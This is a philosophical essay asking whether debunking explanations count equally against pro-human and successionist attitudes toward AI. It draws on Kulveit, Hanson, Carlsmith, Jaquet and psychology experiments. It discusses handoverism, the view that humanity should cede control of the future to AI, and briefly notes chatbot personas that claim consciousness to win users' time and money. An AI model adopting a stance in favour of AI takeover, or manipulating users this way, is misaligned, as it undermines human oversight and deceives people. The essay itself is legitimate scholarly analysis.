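# Do Debunking Explanations Count Equally Against Pro-Human and Successionist Attitudes?

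## What are the two attitudes, and what does it take to debunk one?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least no loss, if AI systems replaced humans, either in steering the future or as the beings whose lives give it value. The opposite, pro-human attitude is the belief or preference that humans and their descendants should continue to exist and to steer the future. By the end of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were taking public positions on this.

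Both sides argue for their own views, and they also offer debunking explanations of each other's. Successionists attribute the pro-human attitude to tribal instinct and fear of difference, while their critics attribute successionism to self-interest, the pursuit of status and relief from guilt. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, for instance, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit treats successionist ideas as a way to escape the discomfort of thinking about AI risk. If such an explanation is correct, it seems to weaken the belief it explains, because the believer might well have formed that belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this reasoning a genealogical debunking argument. Whether such arguments weaken both attitudes equally depends on what each side believes and on how debunking works.

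### Who holds which view

A Business Insider story quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an early exchange at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. The Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human".

Others have since expressed views like Page's. The same essay quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, a movement for faster technological progress, whose writers "have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". The essayist Ginevra Davis, whom Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes as the best guide to this way of thinking, holds that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Davis compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and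 then gives way to the main system. Musk used the same word in a post of 5 October 2026, reproduced in Torres (2026), *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, which called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post does not quite imply that machines should replace our species, as many readers thought, since a bootloader can succeed without being deleted. But it is now hard to tell whether Musk still holds the pro-human attitude he held in 2015.

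The clearest recent statements on the pro-human side come from people who build AI. On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a dispute over whether humans should willingly step aside. In the passages of that report quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Being Against Handoverism*, executives at other companies objected to a view common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion the same day. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the rival company OpenAI,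 went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, citing human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Not everyone believes these statements. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing. Mowshowitz finds that the disavowal matches what Amodei has said in public all along. The disagreement matters for debunking because an explanation of why someone favours AI rule is useless if they do not favour it.

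### Steering the future, and giving it value

Successionism combines two claims that a person can hold separately. Control successionism is the claim that humans should not be the ones in control. Experiential successionism is the claim that a world whose only minds are AIs could be at least as good as a world with humans.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and whose outcome is not already settled, and then to attain them reliably. On this definition, people can hand over many tasks and stay in control. A programmer who has an AI write the code still decides what the program is for. Mowshowitz complains that Mills's report conflates handing over tasks with losing control, since some decisions pass to an AI in any ordinary coding session. Control successionists would let AI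 systems set the goals. The definition also shows that losing control and being succeeded are different events. Chin and colleagues point out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and no successionist hopes for that.

One version of control successionism is called handoverism. In Teslo's description, humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Teslo quotes a later essay by Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", as long as people were first satisfied that its aims were good. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside the companies, but this is one observer's figure and the true level of support is uncertain.

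Some people expect a handover to AI without welcoming it. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that AI rule was "not my preferred outcome", but that it was the only future left once superintelligence arrives, and better than everyone dying. This is a forecast combined with a choice of the lesser evil, not successionism as defined above. A critic would have to challenge the forecast, because explaining why people find AI rule attractive would not undermine this view.

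The claim about experience depends on what AI minds would be like. In *Should The Future Be Human?* Alexander describes two futures. In one, robots and cyborgs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, quarrel over politics, make art that humans could not understand and remember their human forebears fondly. In the other, a machine without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander thinks the permanent loss of consciousness might be a total loss, and would accept AI successors more readily if they were distinct individuals. People who reason like this think a world of machines could be good if the machines had lives worth living, but hardly any of them are successionists about AI as such.

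A person can accept either claim without the other. A handoverist may think that the future's value comes from human lives, and want an AI to look after them. Somebody else may think that an AI-only world would be as good as ours and still insist that humans decide whether it comes about.

The word "descendants" in the pro-human attitude raises a further problem. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir". Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject that idea but still want to become posthumans, by merging with machines or being uploaded to computers, and want posthumans to replace the biological species. Torres counts them among those who favour human extinction, though they would presumably call themselves pro-human. Which description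 fits depends on whether an uploaded mind is a descendant of humanity or a replacement for it, and the dispute over motives doesn't settle that.

The pro-human attitude also mixes concern for people now alive with concern for the human species. A case in Alexander's essay separates the two. An alien fleet approaches Earth, planning to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably just as conscious. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back, and justifies the resistance by rights to life, liberty and property, without appealing to any special worth of *Homo sapiens*. In the happier of Alexander's two stories about AI, by contrast, humans may die out over time without anyone killing them. A person who cares only about people now alive can accept that ending. Conversely, someone might tolerate the death of everyone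 now alive so long as a colony grown from frozen embryos carried on the species. Tribal instinct explains attachment to the species fairly well, but it explains a person's objection to being killed much less well, because that objection needs no loyalty to any group.

### How a debunking argument works

Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, describes genealogical debunking arguments as starting from the causes of our beliefs in some domain and ending with a negative verdict on their epistemic standing, that is, on whether we have any business holding them. The pattern turns up far from ethics. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds it in disputes about colour, mathematics, free will, religion and time. The philosopher François Jaquet uses it against the belief that humans matter more than other animals, which he traces to tribalism, and sets out its parts with unusual clarity.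 In the terms of Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, the argument needs a causal claim and an epistemic claim:

1. This belief comes from that process.
2. The process is off-track for beliefs of this kind: it does not respond to whether they are true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

In Jaquet's example, Pam comes home, sees a kangaroo at the kitchen table, and believes that a marsupial has broken in. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. She should no longer trust her belief, because it came from a drugged visual experience (the causal premise) and such experiences are a bad guide to what is in a kitchen (the epistemic premise).

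What Pam has learned doesn't show that the kitchen is empty, since a kangaroo may have broken in on the night she ate the mushrooms. Her new information is an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Jaquet contrasts it with a rebutting defeater, which gives a reason to think the belief false. If Pam had a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that stayed silent all night, she would have good reason to think there was no kangaroo.

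Debunking arguments undercut the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If somebody persuaded the Musk of 2015 that his preference for humans came from tribal instinct, he should stop relying on that feeling, but he shouldn't adopt Page's view, since he would have heard no argument for it. Likewise, proof that a successionist had fallen for a comforting story would leave open whether the story was true. An undercutting defeater also affects only the support that depends on the bad process. If a sober flatmate had also seen the kangaroo, Pam could go on believing in it on the flatmate's word.

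This is how a careful debunker avoids the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a half-sleeping vision of a snake seizing its own tail. Concluding from this that benzene has no ring would commit the fallacy. A debunker concludes only that a belief lacks justification, and even that conclusion requires the second premise, about the process. The argument would have been fair against Kekulé on the night of the vision, since dreams are a poor guide to molecules, but it fails against chemists today, who believe in the ring because of experiments. The causal premise therefore has to concern what sustains a belief now. Someone who was first drawn to successionism by its glamour and later found good arguments for it is in the modern chemist's position, if those arguments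 are what sustain the belief.

### What makes a process off-track

Most of the difficulty lies in the epistemic premise. Srinivasan considers several versions of it and raises worries about each.

One is insensitivity, which means that you would hold the belief even if it were false, given how you came by it. Everyone's belief that they are not a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, is insensitive, because a brain in a vat would believe the same. If insensitive beliefs are not knowledge, and we know whatever we deduce from what we know, then we do not know that we have hands.

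Another candidate is explanatory inertness, where the best explanation of a belief does not mention its truth. Srinivasan uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which you see children about to set fire to a cat and immediately judge that they are doing wrong. An explanation of your judgement has to mention the petrol and the cat, but it is not obvious that it also has to mention a moral fact. However, facts can explain things without causing them. Geometry explains why a square two inches wide will not fit into a circle two inches across, and moral facts might explain our judgements in a similar way.

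A debunker may instead argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if beliefs with this history matched the truth. Srinivasan answers that two things can correlate without either influencing the other, if the same underlying structure governs both. For example, natural selection favoured creatures who value social harmony. If social harmony really is valuable, it would be no coincidence that their moral beliefs matched the truth.

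The last candidate is unsafety: the believer could easily have gone wrong in a similar case. Johnny guesses that 9 + 8 = 17. He is right, but he could easily have guessed 18, so he does not know it. In our dispute, a debunker might argue that a successionist who had worked in another city, among other friends, would have become pro-human. Srinivasan doubts that a life with a different history is similar enough to count. The debunker could instead claim only that the history is strong *evidence* of unsafety. But then we need to know how such evidence affects a belief that is in fact well founded, as when someone completes a long proof correctly while knowing that they usually make a mistake in proofs of that length.

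Jaquet does not choose between accounts of what makes a process defective, because people can usually agree that a process is defective without agreeing on why. Evidence that it is unreliable is enough. One kind of evidence is that the process has no link to the truth, so any true belief it produces is true by accident. For example, people who relied on Paul the Octopus's predictions at the 2010 football World Cup were often right, but Paul had no access to the outcomes of the matches. Another kind is a record of producing false beliefs, as with horoscopes and wishful thinking. Jaquet argues that tribalism is unreliable on both counts, because it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and has also produced racist beliefs.

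The two charges rest on different assumptions. To point to a record of error, a debunker must already know which outputs were errors. Everyone in this dispute can agree that racism is one, so the charge has a firm basis, though it depends on trusting some moral beliefs. A debunker can charge that there is no link to the truth without identifying any errors. The weakness of this charge is that it easily extends to a great many moral beliefs, since they too have evolutionary causes of some sort.

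A global debunking argument targets all moral judgements, while a local one targets only some. In the usual global version, evolution gave our ancestors a moral sense because it helped them to reproduce, not because it detected moral truths, so no moral belief is justified. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do, argue locally when they try to discredit the common intuition that one must not push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Debunkers of either attitude here need a local argument, because a global one would also undermine their own view. Srinivasan adds that a debunker's argument may undermine its own premises about knowledge, which is the problem of self-defeat. Debunking also may not apply to someone who merely prefers a human future and doesn't claim that the preference is true.

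### Three things "symmetrical" could mean

The claim that the debunking of the two attitudes is symmetrical can mean three things. The weakest is that the same kind of explanation is available for both, a causal story in which truth plays no part. This is easy to show, because one can tell such a story about nearly any belief. A stronger claim is that the explanations have equal force. This requires that the causal stories be about equally well supported, that the processes they describe be about equally insensitive to truth, and that each attitude depend on those processes to about the same degree. The strongest claim is that both attitudes are equally unsupported once the explanations are taken into account. Whether that is true depends on all the other reasons for and against each attitude.

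The same kind of debunking explanation can be available for two beliefs but have different force against each. In a longer version of Pam's morning, she comes home with a friend, Quentin. Pam sees a kangaroo at the table, Quentin sees an empty chair, and each accuses the other of hallucinating. Hallucination could explain either belief, but if only Pam ate the mushrooms, that explanation has real force against hers and almost none against his.

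Now suppose that both of them ate the mushrooms, and that the drug is as likely to hide a real kangaroo as to make them see one that isn't there. The explanation has equal force against both beliefs, and neither friend should trust their eyes. But Quentin's belief that there is no kangaroo still has more support than Pam's belief that there is one, because kangaroos hardly ever get into people's kitchens. Explanations of unequal force can also leave two beliefs equally supported. Suppose Pam took the larger dose, but the local zoo had reported an escaped kangaroo that morning. The explanation then has more force against Pam's belief, but her belief also has more evidence from other sources, so the two friends may end up equally unsure whether a kangaroo is sitting at the table.

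## How has each side explained the other away?

To tell whether successionists or their opponents are in Pam's position, we need to know what causes each side has proposed for the other's view and how good the evidence for them is. Kulveit published the fullest explanation of successionism in October 2025. Explanations of the pro-human attitude are older, and the best experiments supporting them study how people think about animals.

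### A story that relieves tension

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. The explanation treats ideas, or memes, as competing for people's attention, so that some catch on and others die out. An idea can spread because it is useful, like the rule that you stop at a red light, or because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they are doing. Nobody has to design such an idea. People recombine old ideas as they talk, and though most of the combinations go nowhere, people repeat the ones that make them feel better.

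The theory depends on widespread discomfort, and Kulveit finds five sources of it around AI. The first is the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that humans would struggle to control much more powerful minds. They carry on anyway, yet still want to be the heroes of their own stories. The second source is sadness at becoming obsolete, since even a safe AI might make human skill and achievement count for little. The third is dread of a catastrophe. Fourth, people want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to welcome whatever looks inevitable and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Fifth, a few centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict that belief.

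A story that soothes all this must tell people that working on AI makes them heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism does all three. If AI systems are our worthy heirs, then an engineer who hastens their arrival is doing something noble, and a future without humans is nothing to mourn.

Several milder stories also ease the five tensions, as Kulveit acknowledges. An engineer can decide that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI first, that safety research has to happen close to the frontier, or that the risk isn't very high. Successionism is a less common way to ease them. The five tensions might therefore explain why an engineer wants some comforting belief, but not why the engineer chooses successionism over a more ordinary optimism.

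Kulveit explains the content of successionism as a recombination of older ideas. Some are negative views of humanity. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wrote that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life", and guilt over what humans have done to nature can make our replacement seem fair. Other ideas favor AIs, such as the view that the fight against racism and speciesism should extend to digital minds, that AIs are or will be conscious, or that they are our children. Kulveit adds that ethics is confusing enough for people to find a plausible argument for almost anything. A third group of ideas makes the outcome seem inevitable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it. The last idea is the worship of strength. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist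 Manifesto" paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Italian Futurism and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

These intellectual ancestors discredit successionism less than the tensions do. The idea that we shouldn't discriminate on arbitrary grounds is good, and a person who applies it to machines may be reasoning well or badly. Marinetti's influence on a manifesto is embarrassing, but someone could reach the manifesto's conclusion without being influenced by him.

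Kulveit also points out that AI systems can now spread ideas themselves. Some chatbot personas gain users' time and money by claiming to be conscious, so those that claim it persuasively tend to survive. AI companies, by contrast, often instruct their assistants to deny consciousness. Kulveit expects the result to be a soft version of successionism, with much talk of partnership and AI rights, but leaves the overall effect open.

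Kulveit calls successionism "both false and dangerous". When a commenter suggested that many people reach the view by serious reasoning about value and consciousness, Kulveit replied that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of it described in the post, and that competent readers see clear mistakes in the arguments. His theory depends heavily on this reply, because if the arguments for successionism were strong, we would not need dissonance to explain why people accept them. A reader who finds them strong will therefore find the explanation less convincing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a separate objection, that one could write much the same post about AI safety.

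Other writers have proposed different causes. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) discusses "doomer accelerationism", the attitude of people who expect AI to go badly but help build it anyway, and attributes it to a crisis of humanism. If human agency is the foundation of all value, and machines will outdo humans at everything from industry to philosophy, it is hard to know what remains for humanity to do. This explanation is kinder than Kulveit's, because a person who gives up on humanism when its basis seems unsound is at least responding to a reason. Sigal Samuel, speaking with Sean Illing on a Vox podcast, traced successionism to old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. The resemblance is easy to see, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone holds the view because of those ideas.

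Successionism is harder to debunk as status-seeking than it seems. Samuel's article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI should remain a tool. Faggella, who organised the event, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. If Faggella was right, holding successionist views earns people admiration inside a small circle and lowers their standing nearly everywhere else. Status might explain why regular members of that circle hold the view, but it does not explain why anyone would adopt it on their own.

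### Did successionists ever feel the fear?

A commenter on Kulveit's post raised perhaps the most damaging objection to it. Kulveit assumes that successionists are soothing their own fear or sadness, but the commenter thinks many of them "never experience the fear or sadness" because they trust technology to turn out well and never seriously consider that it might not. Another commenter sympathises with the successionist side but does not work in AI, and so denies having the temptations the post describes.

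Kulveit thinks faith in progress causes discomfort because it clashes with the warnings, while the critic thinks it prevents discomfort because people who have it never take the warnings seriously. Both could be right about different people. If the critic is right about most successionists, a debunker could still accuse them of relying on an unexamined habit of mind. That charge would be weaker, though, because expecting good things from technology has often served people well, whereas believing what comforts us has a poor record.

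Neither Kulveit nor the critic cites any measurement, and no study appears to have asked successionists whether AI frightened or saddened them before they adopted the view. The nearest evidence is a poll of the general public. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on 3,008 registered American voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among those issues. This suggests that many people can believe in the danger without seeming very troubled by it, as the critic supposes. Kulveit could answer that putting the subject out of mind is itself a way of coping. The poll also covered ordinary voters, whereas the theory is mainly about people near the laboratories.

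Kulveit's theory can be tested. If it is right, the discomfort should be strongest among people who are socially close to AI development, and it should grow as human-level AI approaches. A survey could ask AI lab staff and programmers in other industries how much AI worries them and whether they would welcome AI successors. If successionism were most common among people who had never worried, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

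People have also tried to explain away the fear of AI in this way. One commenter on the post wondered whether near-certainty of doom might be the comfortable belief, since further bad news then hardly hurts and failing to prevent the disaster is no longer one's own fault. Another recalled the economist Tyler Cowen suggesting that people worry about AI partly because they like feeling that they have secret, high-stakes insight. These are guesses too, and nobody in the discussion offers data for them.

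### Fear of strangers and love of descendants

The main explanation of the pro-human attitude is fear of difference. The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson gave a careful version in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* (2023). He argues that humans are warier of creatures that differ more from them. This is generally sensible, because strange creatures are harder to predict and siding with one's own kind was often an evolutionary advantage. But we evolved to make an exception for offspring. Our children often differ from us more than our friends do, and our grandchildren differ even more, yet we favour them over almost everyone.

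Hanson argues that the exception is too narrow. Few of our ancestors could do much for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, and none had descendants without DNA, so we inherited no instinct to favour such descendants. When people hear that AIs may become very different from us and very capable, they react with the general wariness and want to control or suppress them. Hanson thinks this wariness misfires, because he counts AIs that inherit our humour, stories, markets and law as our descendants.

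Hanson defends that last step in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), using "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our own behaviour and that of our descendants. Hanson argues that most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years, and that AIs that learn to live in our world will pass them on. Hanson compares people who would hold AI back to someone who wants to stop anyone leaving Earth, in case settlers in space one day outnumber those who stayed behind. As long as there are no settlers, there is no enemy group to fear, only some descendants who might live here and others who might live elsewhere.

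Whether the instinct misfires depends on whether "descendant" is an accurate description of AIs. A commenter on *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* replied that humans also evolved instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If advanced AIs turn out to behave more like those threats than like loving great-great-grandchildren, people who fear them are reacting correctly. We can't tell whether the instinct misfires without knowing what AIs will be like, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that. Hanson's reassurance on this point also rests partly on a claim that was easier to make in 2023, that AIs were decades away from doing most human jobs.

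The argument has another gap. Hanson shows, at most, that fear of strange descendants is a mistake by the standard of natural selection, which is success in leaving descendants. To debunk that fear, he would have to show that it is a poor guide to moral truth. If natural selection doesn't track moral truth, an instinct to love our strange descendants would be no more trustworthy than an instinct to fear them. Hanson expects that some readers won't care what evolution favors, and replies that few moral thinkers would give priority to raw fear of "the other". That seems right, but the reply doesn't apply to people who have reasons for their fear.

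The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in 2024. Hanson had accused people who worry about AI of "othering" the machines, that is, of treating them as alien and threatening merely because they are different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be likelier to kill people or seize power, and to have values that would make the future worthless.
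2. In fact AIs are no likelier than future humans to do or be any of this.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Almost everything depends on the second step, and Carlsmith finds Hanson's support for it weak. Hanson expects AIs to have roughly human values because companies will build them to fit into human jobs. Carlsmith objects that a machine can do a human job without sharing human values. Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain us, but these may not protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. Fear of difference is also not always prejudice. If your neighbour Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you have good reason to worry when he gains power. Carlsmith adds that the leading figures who worry about AI are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and do not mind that they are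 made of silicon.

Hanson also supports the second step by arguing that future humans will be stranger than we imagine. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson thinks competition and chance changed them more than rational reflection did. If that continues, our biological descendants may want things that would horrify us even after we thought them over. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but replies that if future humans' values are going to drift into something we'd find worthless, we have a reason to steer those values too rather than relax about AI. Still, most of us feel uneasy about controlling what future generations will care about, and Carlsmith concedes that Hanson is right to connect that unease with plans to control the values of AIs.

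A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a part of Hanson's case that the essay leaves out. Stories of AI takeover often treat all AIs as a single team, although intelligent people, for instance, have never banded together against everyone else. Psychologists know well that people tend to make this mistake of seeing the members of another group as all alike. The tribal explanation here applies to one specific assumption, which a person could correct while keeping the rest of the worry. Another commenter answered that, unless many AIs are reliably on our side, a world of rival AIs might be just as bad for us.

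Matthew Barnett, whose line about hastening the revolution Kulveit cites as an example, argues more generally in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that people who make the survival or power of the human species the chief goal of AI policy probably do so because they are biased in favour of humans. He thinks future AIs will quite likely have interests that matter morally, and that anyone who would treat them differently from humans needs a reason beyond their not being human. Many people cite consciousness as that reason. Barnett is unconvinced, because these AIs would be as complex as human brains, and someone who thinks that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of can hardly be sure that they would feel nothing.

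Readers took Barnett to mean that human extinction might be fine, but Barnett denied it, saying that the death of everyone alive would be a "devastating tragedy". If an AI civilisation carried on afterwards, though, the loss would be "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic scale". So Barnett accepts something close to the successionist claim about experience without wanting AI to replace anyone. The charge of bias likewise concerns people's attachment to the species, not their wish to stay alive.

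Barnett gives no psychological evidence for the bias and infers it from what looks like a lack of good reasons. Some evidence appeared in the replies, and it points the other way. The EA Survey, which covers the effective altruism movement, Barnett's audience, had included a question on whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. About 47% of respondents disagreed and 22.2% agreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, only 29.6% disagreed and 36.6% agreed. If worry about AI came from prejudice against machine minds, the most worried respondents should have been the least likely to agree, but they were more likely to agree than the others. The question was not about who should be in charge, and some respondents may have been thinking of uploaded humans. Even so, the result is some evidence against a simple explanation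 based on bias, at least within this unusual group.

### How people come to rank animals below themselves

The only experiments concern attitudes to animals, which are also the subject of Jaquet's argument from tribalism. According to Jaquet, people habitually notice which groups matter around them, sort individuals into those groups by markers such as language, clothing or skin colour, and then favour their own. They also come to believe whatever would justify the favouritism, for instance that outsiders' interests count for less.

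The psychologist Henri Tajfel showed how little it takes to set this off in experiments on what he called minimal groups. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) outlines the standard design, in which the experimenter assigns people at random to groups with empty names, such as A and B, and asks them to divide resources between two recipients. They know only which group each recipient belongs to, yet they tend to give more to their own. In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel told participants that chance had decided the groups, then had each of them allocate money to the others anonymously. According to Jaquet, participants cared more about beating the other group than about how much their own group received, and would accept less for their own group to keep the gap wide. The sums were small and no one was harmed, but Jaquet reasons that a division as obvious as the one between humans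 and animals should have much stronger effects.

Jaquet cites six 2006 studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues as evidence that people treat animals as an outgroup. In one, British participants received a list of typically English names, such as Edward and Mary, and a list of typically French names, such as Armand and Yvette. Each list appeared beside words suited to people, such as "citizen", and words suited to animals, such as "wild". Participants matched each name with the word that fitted it best, and they matched French names with animal words more often than they did English names. The other studies also found that people associated outgroup names with animal words.

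These results are better evidence of how the British participants saw the French than of how they saw animals. People who already rank animals low, for whatever reason, might compare foreigners to animals to insult them. The studies would then come out the same even if tribalism had nothing to do with the low ranking. Other findings that Jaquet cites fit the theory better. People feel more empathy for abused animals the more closely related those animals are to humans. People who agree with speciesist statements are also more likely to agree with racist, sexist and homophobic ones, which suggests a common cause, though that cause need not be tribalism.

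The second argument starts from the meat paradox. According to Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, most people who eat meat believe that it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, that eating meat harms animals, and that they do not need to eat it, or at least not so much. Eating meat despite these beliefs is uncomfortable. A few of them become vegetarians, and most of the rest ease the discomfort by deciding that animals matter less.

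Several experiments support this. Jaquet (2023), in *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, describes one in which Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Afterwards, the beef-eaters assigned animals a lower moral status than the nut-eaters did. Brock Bastian and colleagues showed people a picture of a lamb or a cow and said either that it would move to another paddock or that it was going to the abattoir. People credited the animal with less of a mind when they thought it would be slaughtered. In a study by Jared Piazza and Loughnan, people who learned that tapirs are intelligent thought better of tapirs, but learning the same about pigs did not improve their view of pigs. This last result is especially useful to a debunker because the participants' beliefs stopped responding to evidence when it was inconvenient.

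Jaquet and Florian Cova ran three online studies to test whether reminding meat-eaters of the ethical problem with eating meat affects speciesist belief itself. They asked participants about their diet and then gave them something to read. In the second study, one group read about the suffering of livestock and the other about growing grain. In the third, one group read an ethical argument for vegetarianism and the other read about its health benefits. Participants then rated nine statements, such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In all three studies, those who had read about the ethical problem gave more speciesist answers.

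The effect was modest. *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* (Hill and Bertrand, 2020) reports scores of roughly 3.6 to 3.8 for the comparison groups and 3.8 to 4.2 for those who had read about the ethics. The 81 vegetarians in the study scored around 2. Jaquet takes the gap between vegetarians and meat-eaters as a sign that dissonance is the main cause of the belief, since all meat-eaters live with some dissonance and vegetarians don't. But among meat-eaters, those who ate meat more often were only slightly more speciesist. The correlation was 0.17, so how often people ate meat accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers.

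Hill and Bertrand think dissonance only strengthens a belief people already hold. They imagine the same study in the United States before the Civil War, with slave owners instead of meat-eaters and statements about race instead of species. Slave owners who had just read a moral case against slavery might well have defended white supremacy more fiercely. Nobody would conclude that racism came from the discomfort of owning slaves, because many people who owned none were racist too. Likewise, a vegetarian who only "rather disagrees" that human interests should always come first may still think they often should. Something other than eating meat must have produced that belief, and we cannot learn from the experiments whether that other process is off-track.

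Jaquet can fall back on a weaker claim, that dissonance explains part of people's confidence and only that part is unjustified. Jaquet then combines the arguments from dissonance and tribalism. Suppose you are 90% confident that humans matter more than animals, and that dissonance contributed 20 points of this and tribalism another 30. Subtracting both leaves 40%, which is too little to support the belief. These numbers are invented, because no one has measured the shares. The two influences also probably overlap, in which case the sum counts some points twice. Gradidge (2021), in a structured review, calls the psychological literature on the meat paradox sparse.

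### From animals to machines

Tajfel's experiments carry over to AI more easily than the others. If people will favour strangers who share a meaningless label, they can surely favour humans over machines. But the recipients in those experiments were all people, and everyone knew that a member of the other group would enjoy the money just as much. Jaquet's arguments likewise concern people who give less weight to animals' interests than to similar human ones, but most people do not believe that AIs have similar interests. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a preregistered study in which 975 participants rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

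Someone who puts humans first and believes that AIs do not suffer isn't discounting their suffering. A debunker could reply that tribalism makes us deny that outsiders have minds, and that meat-eaters do the same to cows. That reply may become important if AIs acquire feelings and people refuse to notice. At present, though, the rating needs no special explanation, since hardly anyone would blame tribalism for our belief that rocks have no feelings.

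The dissonance argument about eating meat applies poorly to chatbots for the same reason. A meat-eater feels torn because they think the cow suffers, but a person who uses a chatbot at work and thinks it feels nothing has no such conflict.

Although the meat studies were designed to discredit a belief in human superiority, they fit the other side of the dispute better and now provide some of the best support for Kulveit's account of successionism. An engineer who suspects that AI might kill everyone but keeps building it is in much the same position as a meat-eater who suspects that the animals they eat suffered. Both can change what they do or what they believe, and changing the belief is usually easier. The support is limited, for the reason that Hill and Bertrand give. Dissonance made meat-eaters surer of something that most people already believe, whereas Kulveit's account requires it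 to lead engineers to a belief that almost nobody starts out with. Nobody seems to have tested this, but someone could give AI engineers an essay on either extinction risk or a harmless topic and then ask how far they agree with successionist statements.

The best-known direct evidence on how people react to AI comes from the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. According to Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they noticed that people seemed defensive when a computer program beat the best human Go players, and quickly turned the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that are shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people broadly agreed with this division. About 800 others then read an article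 about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

Participants who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect and found it repeatedly across studies with 5,111 participants in total. They had predicted it from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others and shift the criteria when a rival catches up. They had also expected people to give lower ratings to attributes that machines share, such as logic, but that did not happen.

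The AI effect is weaker evidence of tribalism than it seems. Participants were saying what makes someone human, not whose interests count for more or who should run the world. A person could think love is essential to being human and still welcome machines that love. People who learn that machines can calculate can also reasonably look elsewhere for what makes humans distinctive. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI and stop changing their idea of humanity in response to it.

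*AI-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which machines with social and emotional skills led people to credit them with something like a human mind, and then to see actual people as less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that people who had watched robots display emotion, for instance by dancing, were more willing to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in capsule dormitories. When the robots had extreme abilities unlike any human's, the effect reversed and people saw one another as more human.

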